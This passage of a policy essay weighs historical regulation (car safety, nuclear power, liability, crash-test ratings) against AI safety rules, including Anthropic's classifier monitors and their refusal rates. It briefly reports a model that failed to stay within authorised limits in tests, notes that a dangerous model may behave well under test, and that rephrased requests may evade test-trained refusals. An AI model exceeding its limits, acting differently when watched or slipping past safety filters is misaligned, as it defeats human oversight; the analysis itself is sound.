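The promotion argument gives us reason to think a complete surprise is less likely, but seeing failures early helps only if people act on them. Chernobyl is a discouraging example. According to a commenter under *Irretrievability*, at least two people had worked out beforehand, in classified reports, how that type of Soviet reactor could explode. The authorities thought the technical fix was too expensive for such a risk, so they told operators to avoid the dangerous conditions, even though the control room didn't display the number operators needed to do so. The fix came only after the explosion in 1986, and waiting that long is tolerable only if people can always recover from the disaster.

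If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, an ordinary safety mandate would come too late, because lawmakers usually wait for harm they can count. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop developers from racing ahead at all, which goes well beyond anything Congress required of carmakers.

### Disasters that people survive

The legal scholar Noam Kolt made a more moderate version of the case in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024). A black swan is an extreme event that is hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards, such as the 2008 financial crisis or the COVID-19 pandemic. Kolt thinks AI could cause such disasters, for example by disabling critical infrastructure or distorting politics. He doesn't expect the market to prevent them, because developers are under pressure to outdo each other and would bear little of the harm to society.

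He proposes five principles. Regulators should try to anticipate large-scale harm. They should use several different kinds of regulation that are unlikely to fail together, choose kinds that can expand as AI spreads, and keep experimenting with new ones. When they compare costs and benefits, they should give extra weight to the worst outcomes.

That last principle could reverse a decision. Suppose a rule would cost $1 billion a year and remove a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of a disaster costing $500 billion. The expected benefit is $500 million a year, so the rule would fail a conventional cost-benefit analysis. A regulator who counted the disaster at three times its monetary cost would adopt the rule. Choosing the multiplier is difficult, because a large enough one would justify almost any rule.

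Kolt rejects much less of the past than Yudkowsky and Soares do. Societies survived the disasters he mentions and studied them afterwards, and he takes his principles from public health, climate policy and financial regulation. Lindsey, writing in the same law review two years later, drew a very different lesson from history and warned against basing rules on "fear of the worst outcome one can imagine."

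### Lives lost while waiting

In 2017 Congress considered two bills, the AV START Act and the SELF DRIVE Act, that would have created a federal framework for driverless cars and overridden some state rules. Safety campaigners warned that the public would become crash test dummies. Unions, trial lawyers and insurers objected too, and both bills failed. From 2018 to 2024, more than 278,000 people died on American roads.

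In *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, published in 2026 by the free-market think tank R Street, Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer argue that excessive caution fills an "invisible graveyard" with people whom a delayed technology would have saved. These deaths don't lead to hearings because nobody can name the victims. Frazier and Thierer accept that seat belts and reversing cameras made driving safer, but they object that campaigners treated the existing rate of road deaths as an acceptable baseline.

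The argument is sound in principle, but 278,000 is the number of people who died, and only some unknown fraction of them died because Congress delayed. If driverless cars had taken over 1 percent of all driving in those years and had been 80 percent safer than human drivers, they would have saved about 2,200 people. That is a serious loss, but less than 1 percent of the 278,000 deaths. Frazier and Thierer admit that the bills wouldn't have prevented every death, but they don't estimate how many they would have prevented. They also rely on hindsight. A federal law that helped Waymo in 2017 would also have helped Uber and Cruise, which had poor safety records.

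Road deaths also make unusually good evidence for this argument. A driverless car replaces a human driver whose record is known, so anyone can compare the two. A general-purpose AI model often has no existing death toll to reduce, though it does for some uses, such as finding new medicines, and a rule that delayed those could lead to deaths. But Frazier and Thierer want Congress to stop states from regulating how companies train, test and launch their leading models, and we can learn little from driverless cars about the harm such state rules would do. A two-week safety test, for example, would be very different from nine years without a federal law.

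### The man with the red flag

A well-known example of excessive caution is the British law that required a man with a red flag to walk in front of every motor vehicle. *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024), published by the conservative think tank AEI, uses it to show how regulators mistake a new danger for an old one. Regulators knew that runaway horses were more dangerous at speed, so they slowed cars to walking pace. But a trained driver controlled a car better than a coachman controlled a horse. The rule delayed the benefits of faster travel and gave people who relied on the flag no reason to learn how to behave around fast cars. AEI suggests that AI regulators are making much the same mistake when they use risk-management tools that assume known consequences and measurable risks.

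Lindsey's more detailed account changes the lesson somewhat. Parliament passed the Act in 1865, about twenty years before the petrol car. Members were thinking of steam engines that could weigh fourteen tons, and they had heard of fatal accidents. The Act limited speeds to 4 mph on open roads and 2 mph in towns, and required a crew of three, one of whom walked at least sixty yards ahead with the flag. The rule was originally a response to a real and very heavy machine, not a confusion between cars and horses. The mistake was to leave it in place when a much lighter machine arrived. Parliament freed cars from the flag in 1896 and raised the limit to 14 mph.

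Critics often add that Britain lost its early lead in car-making because of the Act. Lindsey reports this opinion but says that proving it is beyond the scope of his article. The story is good evidence that a rule can stay in force after its purpose is gone, but it is much weaker evidence that precaution ruined an industry.

AEI's general point still holds after the correction. Regulators facing a new technology tend to use whatever tools worked on the last one. This is a problem for anyone who wants to regulate AI like aircraft, because aviation tools rely on engineers being able to list the ways a part might fail.

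### Companies that write their own rules

Horse-drawn carriage operators and railway companies helped bring about the 1865 Act by lobbying hard for limits on their new competitor. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends a regulator or a law to its own benefit.

The Meat Inspection Act of 1906 is a subtler case. The largest American meatpackers opposed federal inspection until Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described the filth in their plants and destroyed public trust in their products. According to Lindsey, the big firms then saw inspection as a way to win customers back and supported the law on condition that taxpayers paid for it. The remaining costs and paperwork were harder on their smaller competitors. Lindsey relies here largely on an unpublished paper and on a 1963 history that is hostile to big business, so the firms' motives are open to argument.

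The rules that large AI companies favour might raise costs for competitors, as critics say of Anthropic's proposals, or might demand very little. The Los Angeles Times columnist worries mostly about weak rules, and points out that the White House accord does not mention government oversight. OpenAI had proposed in June that the main federal overseer of AI should be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of a government standards institute. The columnist doubts that the centre could be independent, because nearly every AI company belongs to a consortium that the institute runs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has told Politico that he favours a "lighter touch" and that the world should accept some bad things in return for AI's benefits.

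Capture is a good reason to distrust a particular rule, but not to go without rules, because then the companies decide everything. Lindsey suggests copying the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose inspectors have offices inside power plants but report to administrators outside them. That arrangement lets inspectors learn how a plant works without making its owner their boss. It might be harder to staff for AI, since so many of the experts work for a few developers.

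### Lawsuits instead of mandates

Critics of mandates can also say that liability already disciplines AI companies. Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, argues that product liability and other longstanding laws already cover how these companies develop and sell AI. She wants officials to enforce those laws and doesn't argue that they make regulation unnecessary, but critics who do can cite her point.

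Courts can require more care than is customary in an industry. In 1932 a court found that a tugboat's owner had breached its duty of care because the tug had no working radio receiver, even though most tugs had none. A radio was cheap compared with the lost cargo. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to argue that voluntary AI safety standards may already have legal force, because a court could treat them as evidence of reasonable practice. A developer couldn't then defend itself by showing that its competitors also failed to follow them.

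Liability has an advantage over a mandate because no regulator has to know which precaution to require. Suppose a developer has $10 billion in assets and could take a precaution that cuts the chance of an accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. The accident would do $5 billion of harm. If a court would make the developer pay for all of it, the precaution saves the developer an expected $50 million. The developer will buy the precaution at any price below $50 million, which is what society would want.

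Now suppose the accident would do $1 trillion of harm. The precaution, which cuts the risk by one percentage point, is then worth $10 billion to society. But the developer, like the steamboat owner, can lose only what it owns, so the precaution is worth only $100 million to it. If the precaution costs $500 million, the developer won't take it, and making the accident ten times worse wouldn't change that. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, named this the judgment-proof problem in 1986, because a firm without enough money to pay is protected from the court's judgment.

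Compulsory insurance would help if the premium reflected the whole risk, though insurers would have to set that premium without a record of past losses. Nuclear power shows that insurance can fall far short of covering the risk. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the industry must pay after an accident to the most insurance it can obtain. Kierans and colleagues point out that the Act gets money to victims quickly but does nothing to limit the damage itself. They suggest that a similar cap might persuade AI developers to accept strict safety standards. A cap would also reduce what a careless developer stands to lose, so the standards would need to be good enough to make up for the weaker incentive to be careful.

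Liability is therefore a reasonable alternative to mandates for accidents that a developer could pay for, provided the victims can show who caused them. It is least useful for the disasters that worry Kolt, and useless for the human extinction that worries Yudkowsky and Soares, because no courts would remain.

### Seven questions in dispute

Much of the disagreement depends on seven factual questions. The table gives the answer each view relies on, whether or not its supporters have stated it.

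| Question | History is a good guide | History is too reassuring | History is too kind to mandates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will safety cost developers less than they predict? | Yes, as it did for many older industries | Either answer will do, since no saving is worth extinction | No, costs will be as high as feared, as they were for nuclear plants |
| Will published ratings make buyers choose safer AI? | Yes, if buyers can understand and trust them | No, or only for faults that show up in tests | Yes, so a mandate is unnecessary |
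| Will the first company to adopt safety gain customers? | Yes, at least once buyers can see the difference | No, careful companies will fall behind in the race | Yes, so companies will act without a law |
| Can developers learn enough from small failures when severe ones are rare? | Yes, if they report and study them | No, the worst failure will be different and final | Yes, so lawmakers can wait for evidence |
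| Can outsiders check that a developer complies? | Yes, with competent and independent auditors | Not reliably, because a dangerous model may behave well under test | Only at a high cost, and companies may influence the auditors |
| Can rules keep up with new models? | Yes, if an agency can revise them quickly | No, so governments must set limits in advance | No, they will become obsolete like the red flag |
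| Can rules bind foreign and open-weight competitors? | Yes, for the most part, through control over who may sell | They must, because one reckless developer is enough | No, so strict rules will hand the market to China |

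## Whether safety will cost AI developers less than predicted

In 1966 Henry Ford II called the first federal car-safety standards unreasonable and said that if his company couldn't meet them, "we'll have to close down." The quote is from the Cry Wolf Project's *Auto Safety*, a collection of such predictions compiled by campaigners for regulation. Ford stayed open, and by 2002 the main safety standards added about $710 to the cost of a new car. Kahane's *Cost per life saved by the federal motor vehicle safety standards*, the source of that figure, estimates that the technologies behind the standards saved 20,851 lives that year.

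Ford's survival shows only that a company's worst fear didn't come true. People who expect AI safety to be affordable often have stories like this in mind. Lawmakers need to know whether careful forecasts also tend to be too high, and the evidence for that is weaker.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, compared regulators' forecasts of compliance costs, made before rules took effect, with later estimates of the actual costs. They looked at 28 rules, mostly on pollution and workplace safety. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules, too low for three, and roughly right or impossible to judge for the other 11.

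Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson also looked at unit costs, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution. The two federal agencies that regulate the environment and workplaces issued most of the rules, and they underestimated these costs about as often as they overestimated them. The researchers' 1999 working paper, which covers 25 rules, gives a full count. It treats a forecast as accurate if the actual cost came within about 25 percent of it.

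| | Too high | Too low | Accurate | Could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 12 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Unit cost | 12 | 6 | 7 | 0 |

A rule's total cost can be lower than predicted because the rule achieved less than expected. In 1976 the workplace regulator limited emissions from coke ovens, which turn coal into fuel for steelmaking. Companies spent far less than forecast, mainly because many didn't fully comply, even though the unit cost was higher than forecast. As Harrington and colleagues put it, "Society pays less, and it gets less." A low total cost therefore doesn't by itself show that a regulation succeeded.

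Cost forecasts can be too high most of the time and still be right on average. Suppose a rule has an 80 percent chance of costing $50 million and a 20 percent chance of costing $300 million. The best forecast of its average cost is $100 million, which will be too high four times out of five. Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, argues that compliance costs probably have this lopsided pattern, so frequent overestimates don't prove that regulators are biased. He tested 18 pairs of forecasts and outcomes and could not rule out that the forecasts were right on average, though with so few pairs he might have missed a real bias. His stronger criticism is that the forecasts were often far off in either direction.

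A larger comparison gives less reason to expect costs to come in reliably below forecasts. The *2005 Report to Congress on the Costs and Benefits of Federal Regulations*, from the White House budget office (OMB), covered 47 rules. By Simpson's count, 40 of them had comparable cost figures, and the forecasts were too high for 16, too low for 12 and about right for 12.

The car-safety agency did well in that comparison. According to an OMB passage quoted in Lutter (2013), *Regulatory policy*, it overestimated costs three times, underestimated them twice and was accurate three times. One of its worst errors was an underestimate. The brake light high in a car's rear window cost about twice what the agency had forecast, according to a footnote in Harrington and colleagues. The agency can check its forecasts because it keeps measuring what its standards cost. Its latest cost study, Simons (2024),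 *Cost and Weight Added by the FMVSS*, covers cars from model years 1968 to 2019.

Industry forecasts have a much worse record. Simpson describes a 1997 study of 12 environmental and workplace rules that concentrated on the industries' own estimates. All 12 estimates were too high, and 11 were more than double the eventual cost. So if history is a guide, AI developers will probably find safety cheaper than they predict, but a competent regulator's estimate could easily be too low.

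### Why compliance became cheaper

The most important reason safety rules cost less than predicted is that businesses redesign how they work. In the 1970s, US officials expected a proposed limit on the chemical hexachlorobenzene in cattle to force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 animals. Once the limit was official, farmers changed their practices and had to destroy only three cows. Harrington and colleagues give a more industrial example in vinyl chloride, a toxic gas used to make plastic. Within a year of the rule, a company was selling a process that both cut workers' exposure and improved production, and the direct costs were about a quarter of the forecast or less.

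Regulators find such changes hard to predict. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) examined 13 major environmental rules and found that, for nearly 70 percent of them, firms complied in ways substantially different from what the agency had expected. Firms can do this only if a rule leaves them a choice. The 1999 working paper included eight rules that used tradable permits or charges, which let each firm look for its own cheapest method, and agencies overestimated the costs of seven of them.

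Companies don't always respond to a safety mandate by redesigning their processes. When the US workplace regulator limited lead exposure in 1978, it expected smelters to adopt new technology. But the only US smelter using one of the new processes went bankrupt, and another process was still "on the horizon" in 1995. Employers mostly gave workers protective gear instead.

Costs can also fall through scale and learning. A carmaker that spends $50 million on the tools to make a new belt buckle adds $50 to the cost of each car if it sells a million cars, and $5 if it sells ten million. The workers who fit the buckle also find quicker ways to do it as they repeat the job. Scale and learning can't help much unless the company makes roughly the same thing many times.

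The last cause is that regulators get most of their figures from the firms that would have to pay. Firms may exaggerate on purpose, but their estimates can be too high even when they don't. If a regulator asks what a proposal would cost, a firm's analyst may quote the price of equipment already on sale, because engineering something cheaper would waste money if the rule changed. Firms also complain about forecasts that are too low, while nobody has much reason to correct ones that are too high. And proposals often do change. Harrington and colleagues cite a study that found cost-saving changes during the drafting of all 12 rules it examined, and they suspect that agencies often fail to update the forecast. When that happens, the forecast is for a stricter rule than the one firms eventually obey.

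### Reactors that became more expensive

US nuclear power is the usual counterexample. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) covers five decades of construction and finds that later plants of a given design cost more than the first, although learning should have made them cheaper.

The study found that the cost of a nuclear reactor's containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and that safety rules explain only some of that increase. More than half of the rise in plant costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" items outside the standard reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. Some of the extra supervision may have been there to satisfy inspectors, so the effect of regulation can't be separated exactly from other causes.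 But the study doesn't support the common claim that regulation alone made reactors unaffordable.

An individual nuclear rule could still cost less than predicted. OMB lists a 1984 rule on reactors that fail to shut down automatically in an emergency, which cost about half what the nuclear regulator had expected. A regulator can overestimate the cost of a single rule while the whole product becomes steadily more expensive. Harrington and colleagues noticed that people who think regulation costs more than forecast usually point to entire programmes, while those who think it costs less point to single rules.

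Reactor builders had to cope with changing sites and conditions, so experience with one plant helped less with the next than they had hoped. A frontier AI developer is in a similar position, because each new model it tests is something it has never built before.

### A filter that needed less computing

Anthropic has twice measured the cost of one AI safety measure, classifiers. These are small AI models that watch conversations with its main model and block information about weapons such as nerve agents. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), one classifier read what the user wrote and another read the answer as the main model produced it. Together they increased the computing needed to run the service by 23.7 percent and the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal in every 260 requests.

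A year later, Anthropic had a much cheaper design, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). A very simple detector uses the internal calculations the main model already does when writing an answer to estimate whether the conversation is becoming dangerous. This takes almost no extra computing. The detector sends only about 5.5 percent of conversations to a larger classifier for a closer look. The new system's extra computing is 3.5 percent of what the earlier system needed. If the earlier system still added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the service, the new one would add about 0.8 percent.

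In a month's trial on real traffic, the new system refused 0.05 percent of requests, or one in 2,000, compared with 0.38 percent for the earlier design. The fall in refusals is smaller than this comparison suggests, because when Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the earlier design, it refused only 0.073 percent. An intermediate design refused even fewer, 0.036 percent, but needed about eight times as much computing as the new system. These figures count every refusal, including justified ones, so the rate of wrongful refusals can't be higher and may be lower.

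This is the same kind of redesign that made the vinyl chloride rule cheap, and it happened within about a year. Anthropic reports that the cheaper system also protected better, whereas the coke oven companies saved money by doing less. Scale also lowers the cost per customer, because a developer that has trained a classifier can run copies of it for all its customers. But the figures leave out the salaries and testing that went into the design, which would be a greater burden for a small company. They also cover only one safety measure against one group of dangers.

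Anthropic may have had a reason to present the costs as low. Most firms that supply estimates want to discourage a rule, whereas Anthropic supports stricter regulation and markets itself partly on safety. Harrington and colleagues give a possible precedent in the chemical company DuPont, which held patents on substitutes for ozone-damaging gases and may have seen a ban on those gases as a chance to win market share. A regulator should be wary of a low estimate from such a company, just as it should be wary of Ford's prediction. Anthropic's figures are more useful than most forecasts because they were measured on a working system, and another developer could check them by building a similar one.

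### Arguing over the price of the EU AI Act

Forecasts of the cost of AI rules already differ widely. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank often critical of technology regulation, published *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* The report predicted that the EU's proposed Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20 percent.

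The think tank used figures from a study that CEPS, a research institute in Brussels, had helped prepare for the European Commission. CEPS researchers objected that the think tank had misread the figures. The study had put the extra cost at up to 17 percent of the investment in an AI system, but only for a firm that had not already taken any of the required precautions. The estimate also applied only to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, which the Commission expected to make up 5 to 15 percent of all AI systems.

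The second objection greatly changes the estimated total. If European firms spend €100 million on AI and the 17 percent applies to all of it, the Act costs them €17 million. If it applies to a tenth, the Act costs them €1.7 million. The two sides could therefore agree on the unit cost and still disagree tenfold about the total. Many of the older overestimates came from this kind of mistake about quantity.

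There isn't yet enough experience with AI rules to settle the argument. The EU has postponed its high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), so the actual cost of complying with them is unknown. The original proposal also contained little about frontier developers. The EU's duties for general-purpose models and California's SB 53 already apply, but OMB excluded rules that had been in effect for less than several years, and by that standard it is too early to judge either.

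When someone measures the cost of SB 53, it may well be low, because a company that had already written a safety framework would have little new to pay for. We could infer very little from a low figure about the cost of a law that required a model to pass a test before release.

### When safety costs time

A seat belt adds a part to each car, but workers can fit it without stopping production. For a frontier AI developer, the main burden of safety measures may be delay, as it was for OpenAI in 2026.

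OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused, for two weeks, the training that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*, which it published in September. That month, after another incident, it paused nearly all training and testing of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Reuters then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

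We can learn almost nothing from the historical evidence about costs such as disrupted production and slower innovation. Harrington and colleagues list what regulators usually count, and note that forecasts include equipment and running costs but leave out these other costs. The later figures generally leave them out too. The forecasts that turned out too high were therefore forecasts of spending on things like filters and machinery, and nobody had tested whether forecasts of lost time would also have been too high. Fraas and colleagues say that costs missing from a forecast mainly lead regulators to underestimate the total.

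An example with invented figures shows how much delay can matter. A carmaker sells a million cars at $30,000 each and adds a $300 safety part to each one. If it can't raise its prices, the part costs it $300 million, or 1 percent of its $30 billion in revenue.

Suppose a developer has a new model ready that would be the best on the market for about seven weeks, until a competitor's next release. The new model would earn $100 million a week while it led and $40 million a week afterward, the same as the developer's older model earns now. Releasing it at once would earn the developer $700 million over the seven weeks. If the developer holds it back for two weeks of safety work, it earns $40 million a week for two weeks and $100 million a week for five, or $580 million in total. The delay costs the developer $120 million, or 17 percent of what it would have earned by releasing the model at once.

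That comparison slightly overstates the cost of caution, because a model keeps earning money after it loses the lead. If this one brought in $40 million a week for the rest of the year, the loss would be about 5 percent of the year's revenue. But a developer that releases several models a year would face the same loss each time.

Practice also might not do much to reduce the share of a developer's lead that safety work takes up. If the developer learned to do the work in one week, it would lose $60 million. But if competition had meanwhile shortened its lead to three and a half weeks, the delay would still take up two-sevenths of that lead.

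A mandate would change this calculation more than practice would. In the example, the developer loses money because its competitor doesn't wait. If the law made every developer hold its next model for two weeks, the competitor's release would also come two weeks later, and the developer would get its full seven weeks in the lead. It would earn $780 million over nine weeks, the same as if nobody had waited, though customers would lose out by getting a better model two weeks late. This holds only if the law covers all the serious competitors, including foreign ones.

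So the cost of delay, like the steamboat owner's repair bill, is a stronger argument against relying on voluntary safety than against a mandate.

Some delays should still shrink. A developer can prepare its tests while a model is in training and run some safeguards alongside the system they will replace. Anthropic tested its new classifier on live traffic for a month in "shadow" mode, which assesses conversations without blocking any, so customers did not have to wait for the trial to finish. Paperwork should also become cheaper as companies reuse their frameworks and incident forms.

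Testing the models themselves is less likely to follow this pattern. Developers will get faster at running each test, but more capable models can do longer and more complicated tasks, and someone has to check how they behave during those tasks. If a model can work alone for a week, an evaluator who watches it for an afternoon may miss the behaviour that matters. So the number of tests could grow faster than the cost of each one falls.

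When a developer holds a release because of an unsolved problem, the delay lasts until someone finds a remedy. OpenAI could not have released GPT-6.1 Astra on time simply by running its tests more efficiently, because the tests had worked and the model had failed them. The first remedy may take a month or several years, but later holds for the same problem should be shorter as long as the remedy still works on the next model.

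A lawmaker who receives a developer's cost forecast should therefore ask how much of it is for filters and paperwork and how much is for delay. History and Anthropic's measurements both justify scepticism about large figures for filters and paperwork. They don't justify the same scepticism about figures for delay, though the lawmaker should ask whether the developer has assumed that its competitors would be free to carry on.

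## Whether published ratings make buyers choose safer AI

A crash-test rating lets a shopper compare the safety of two cars without knowing any engineering. A laboratory follows the same written procedure for every car, driving it into a barrier at a set speed with dummies in the seats. Engineers convert the forces on the dummies into a score, which appears in showrooms and on review websites. Carmakers that want to attract shoppers who compare these scores have a reason to improve their designs, even if no law requires it.

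Some opponents of AI mandates expect AI ratings to work the same way. For that to happen, the grades would have to reflect how safe the models are, and customers would have to care about the kind of safety the grades measure.

### Three crash-test programmes

The US government's New Car Assessment Program crashes cars head-on into a fixed barrier at 35 mph and awards up to five stars. In 2011 the agency that runs it tightened the thresholds, switched to a smaller dummy and added a sideways crash into a pole. *Are Coarse Ratings Fine?* (Liu, Ranjan and Shiller, 2020) reports that most vehicles still earn four or five stars, so the stars often can't help a shopper choose between two cars.

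US insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959. Since 1995 it has crashed cars into a barrier at 40 mph, with only part of the car's front hitting the barrier. It grades each car good, acceptable, marginal or poor in each of several tests and gives the best performers a "Top Safety Pick" badge, which carmakers use in their advertisements.

Euro NCAP, whose backers include European governments and motoring clubs, published its first results in 1997. Its star ratings are separate from the legal approval a car needs to go on sale, so a car can be sold legally in Europe and still score poorly.

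The scores do seem to reflect real differences in safety. The insurers' institute compared its ratings with 12 years of federal records of fatal crashes. Insurance-Canada.ca's *Crash Tests are Good Predictor of what will Happen to Occupants* (2004) reports that drivers of cars rated good were much less likely to die in serious frontal crashes than drivers of cars rated poor.

### What buyers do with a score

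An early study suggested that buyers took no notice of televised crash tests. In *Crash Test Dummies?*, Pruitt and Hoffer (2004) found no effect on market shares or share prices when NBC's *Dateline* showed the insurers' tests to a national audience. They suggest that the way the programme presented the tests may have been to blame, but buyers also already had a roughly correct idea of which cars were safe, so the broadcasts may not have told them much.

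The insurers' institute surveyed dealers and got a very different answer. In August 2012 it announced that the Volvo S60 had done well in a difficult new test. Dealers who supplied figures for the *Survey of Volvo dealers about effects of small overlap frontal crash test* sold 41 percent more S60s in the week after the announcement than in the week before. A second survey, *Effects of small overlap frontal crash test results on vehicle sales*, compared the Subaru Forester, which did well in the same test, with the Jeep Patriot, which did badly. Forester sales rose 14 percent in a week and Patriot sales fell 2 percent.

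These figures are weak evidence. Sales in a single week can jump for many reasons, people who shop for Volvos may care about safety more than most, and the institute was measuring its own influence. Sales of all Subaru models rose 11 percent that week, so the Forester did only slightly better than the rest of the range. The Jeep Patriot's poor score also seems to have hurt its sales very little, which weakens the case that ratings steer buyers away from bad cars.

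The best evidence comes from a working paper, *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?* (Duong and Scott, 2025). The insurers' institute changes the criteria for its badge most years, so a car could lose the badge without becoming any less safe. For example, one of the institute's eight tests had no bearing on the award for 2018 models, but 2019 models needed at least an "acceptable" result in it. Duong and Scott compared sales of cars with the same test results but different awards, using new-car registrations in Texas from 2014 to 2019. They estimate that the badge raised demand for a model by about 11 percent, which would take a typical model from 0.6 percent of the market to about 0.66 percent.

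Some of that increase comes from carmakers and dealers, who promote a car more once it has won the badge. A carmaker deciding whether to redesign a car would value the extra sales whether they came from the badge itself or from the promotion. But advertising may explain why a badge sells cars when a television report on crash tests apparently didn't.

Liu and colleagues found a similar preference for the badge in national sales from 2013 to 2017. They also found that buyers looked only at the badge, although the institute's grades for each test were publicly available. Unfortunately, the badge leaves out a lot. A car that does extremely well in most tests but badly in one may miss out on the badge, while a less safe car earns it by barely meeting every threshold.

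Liu and colleagues simulated what would happen if buyers instead saw a single number based on the estimated risk of a driver dying in each car. Driver deaths fell by 7.4 percent if prices stayed the same, and by 5.2 percent if carmakers adjusted their prices. The simulation assumes that people would respond to an unfamiliar number as strongly as to a badge, which seems optimistic.

Most people don't study crash-test results, so *Unsafe at Any Algorithm* is right that buyers "do not systematically seek out crash-test ratings," though they don't have to if the seller shows them the ratings. The essay also claims that every study has refuted the idea that buyers will choose safety, but it doesn't name one, and Duong and Scott's result contradicts the claim.

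### How carmakers responded

Even a modest effect on buyers can matter a lot to manufacturers. Suppose a carmaker sells 50,000 of a model each year and earns $2,000 on each. An 11 percent increase in sales would be worth $11 million a year, so the carmaker should be willing to spend up to that amount to win the badge.

Carmakers may also act before a test begins. Unusually many American models had major redesigns in 1995, when the insurers' institute started frontal tests it had announced beforehand. Among cars from before 1995, newer designs did no better in the tests than older ones, but results improved after that. Carmakers were also preparing for a federal airbag requirement in those years, so the tests may not explain all of the improvement. Still, carmakers seem to have taken the tests seriously at a time when Pruitt and Hoffer could find no effect on sales. Engineers and executives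 may dislike a public failure more than its effect on sales would justify.

The usual European example is the Rover 100, a small car that got one star out of four in Euro NCAP's first tests. Rover stopped making it before the end of 1997. The design dated from 1980 and would soon have been discontinued anyway, so the rating probably hastened the decision more than it caused it.

Carmakers strengthened their designs to pass the test that the Volvo S60 had passed in 2012, but some strengthened only the side that the insurers' institute tested. In this "small overlap" test, only a quarter of the car's front hits the barrier, on the driver's side, much as if the car had clipped a tree. In 2016 the institute tried the same crash on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, and only one protected the passenger equally well. The institute began rating the passenger side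 the following year.

The manufacturers hadn't cheated, and they really had made drivers safer. But they had spent their money on the protection that earned a score, and passengers got less because nobody was measuring theirs. AI developers could similarly train a model to refuse the kinds of dangerous request that appear in a well-known test. The model's score would improve, but a slightly different request might still work. Raters would find this gap much harder to close, because a car has only two front corners to check, whereas people can phrase a dangerous request in countless ways.

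### Grading AI developers

The best-known rating of AI developers is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. The index comes out twice a year. For the latest edition, from July 2026, the institute collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, which fall into six groups. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and a company's overall grade is the average of its grades for the six groups.

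| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | C- |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Most of the 37 headings concern what companies publish, promise or do internally, such as whether they protect whistleblowers. Others cover whether a company tests for dangerous abilities and lets outsiders test too. Only four are scores from tests of how safely the models behave. A similar car rating would give a manufacturer most of its marks for running crash tests and publishing the results, and only a few for how well the car protected the dummy.

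The table shows this effect. Meta ranks above the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud overall, but below both for current harms, the group that contains the four test scores. Meta had published a detailed safety framework, and neither of the others had one. A framework is worth having, but a customer who took the overall grade as a measure of how Meta's models behave would be misled. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) similarly warns business readers that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs.

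The experts rely mainly on public information. Five of the nine companies answered the institute's questionnaire, but Mistral, which ranked last, did not. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Mistral responded that the framework doesn't suit its open-weight approach to developing AI. The Future of Life Institute admits that it can't easily distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. The insurers' institute can buy and crash-test a Volvo itself, so it doesn't have to depend on what Volvo discloses.

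SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates only companies' safety frameworks. In July 2025 it scored them against 65 criteria. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), 0 percent on a criterion meant that the framework didn't mention it, and 100 percent meant exemplary practice. Anthropic came first with 35 percent, OpenAI had 33 and xAI had 18. In a later paper, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in other dangerous industries.

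Agreement between the two schemes would be less reassuring than it sounds because the Future of Life Institute grades frameworks under headings borrowed from SaferAI, although its experts award the grades independently.

Other ratings are closer to crash tests because they assess the models themselves. In 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance promoted free scorecards that give each model a risk rating, so that a company can choose one without paying for its own tests. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker of how models behave as agents. The tracker found large differences between leading models, and open-weight models did worst. A business about to give an agent access to its email would probably learn more from a good rating of this kind than from the developer's whistleblowing policy.

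### Pressure without buyers

The Future of Life Institute hopes that making companies easy to compare will create "reputational pressure" on them, even if shoppers don't respond. The redesigns of 1995 suggest that this can work. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after improving its framework, which may reflect such pressure. But European and American legal deadlines were approaching, and several companies published fuller frameworks around the same time, so the law could explain the improvement equally well.

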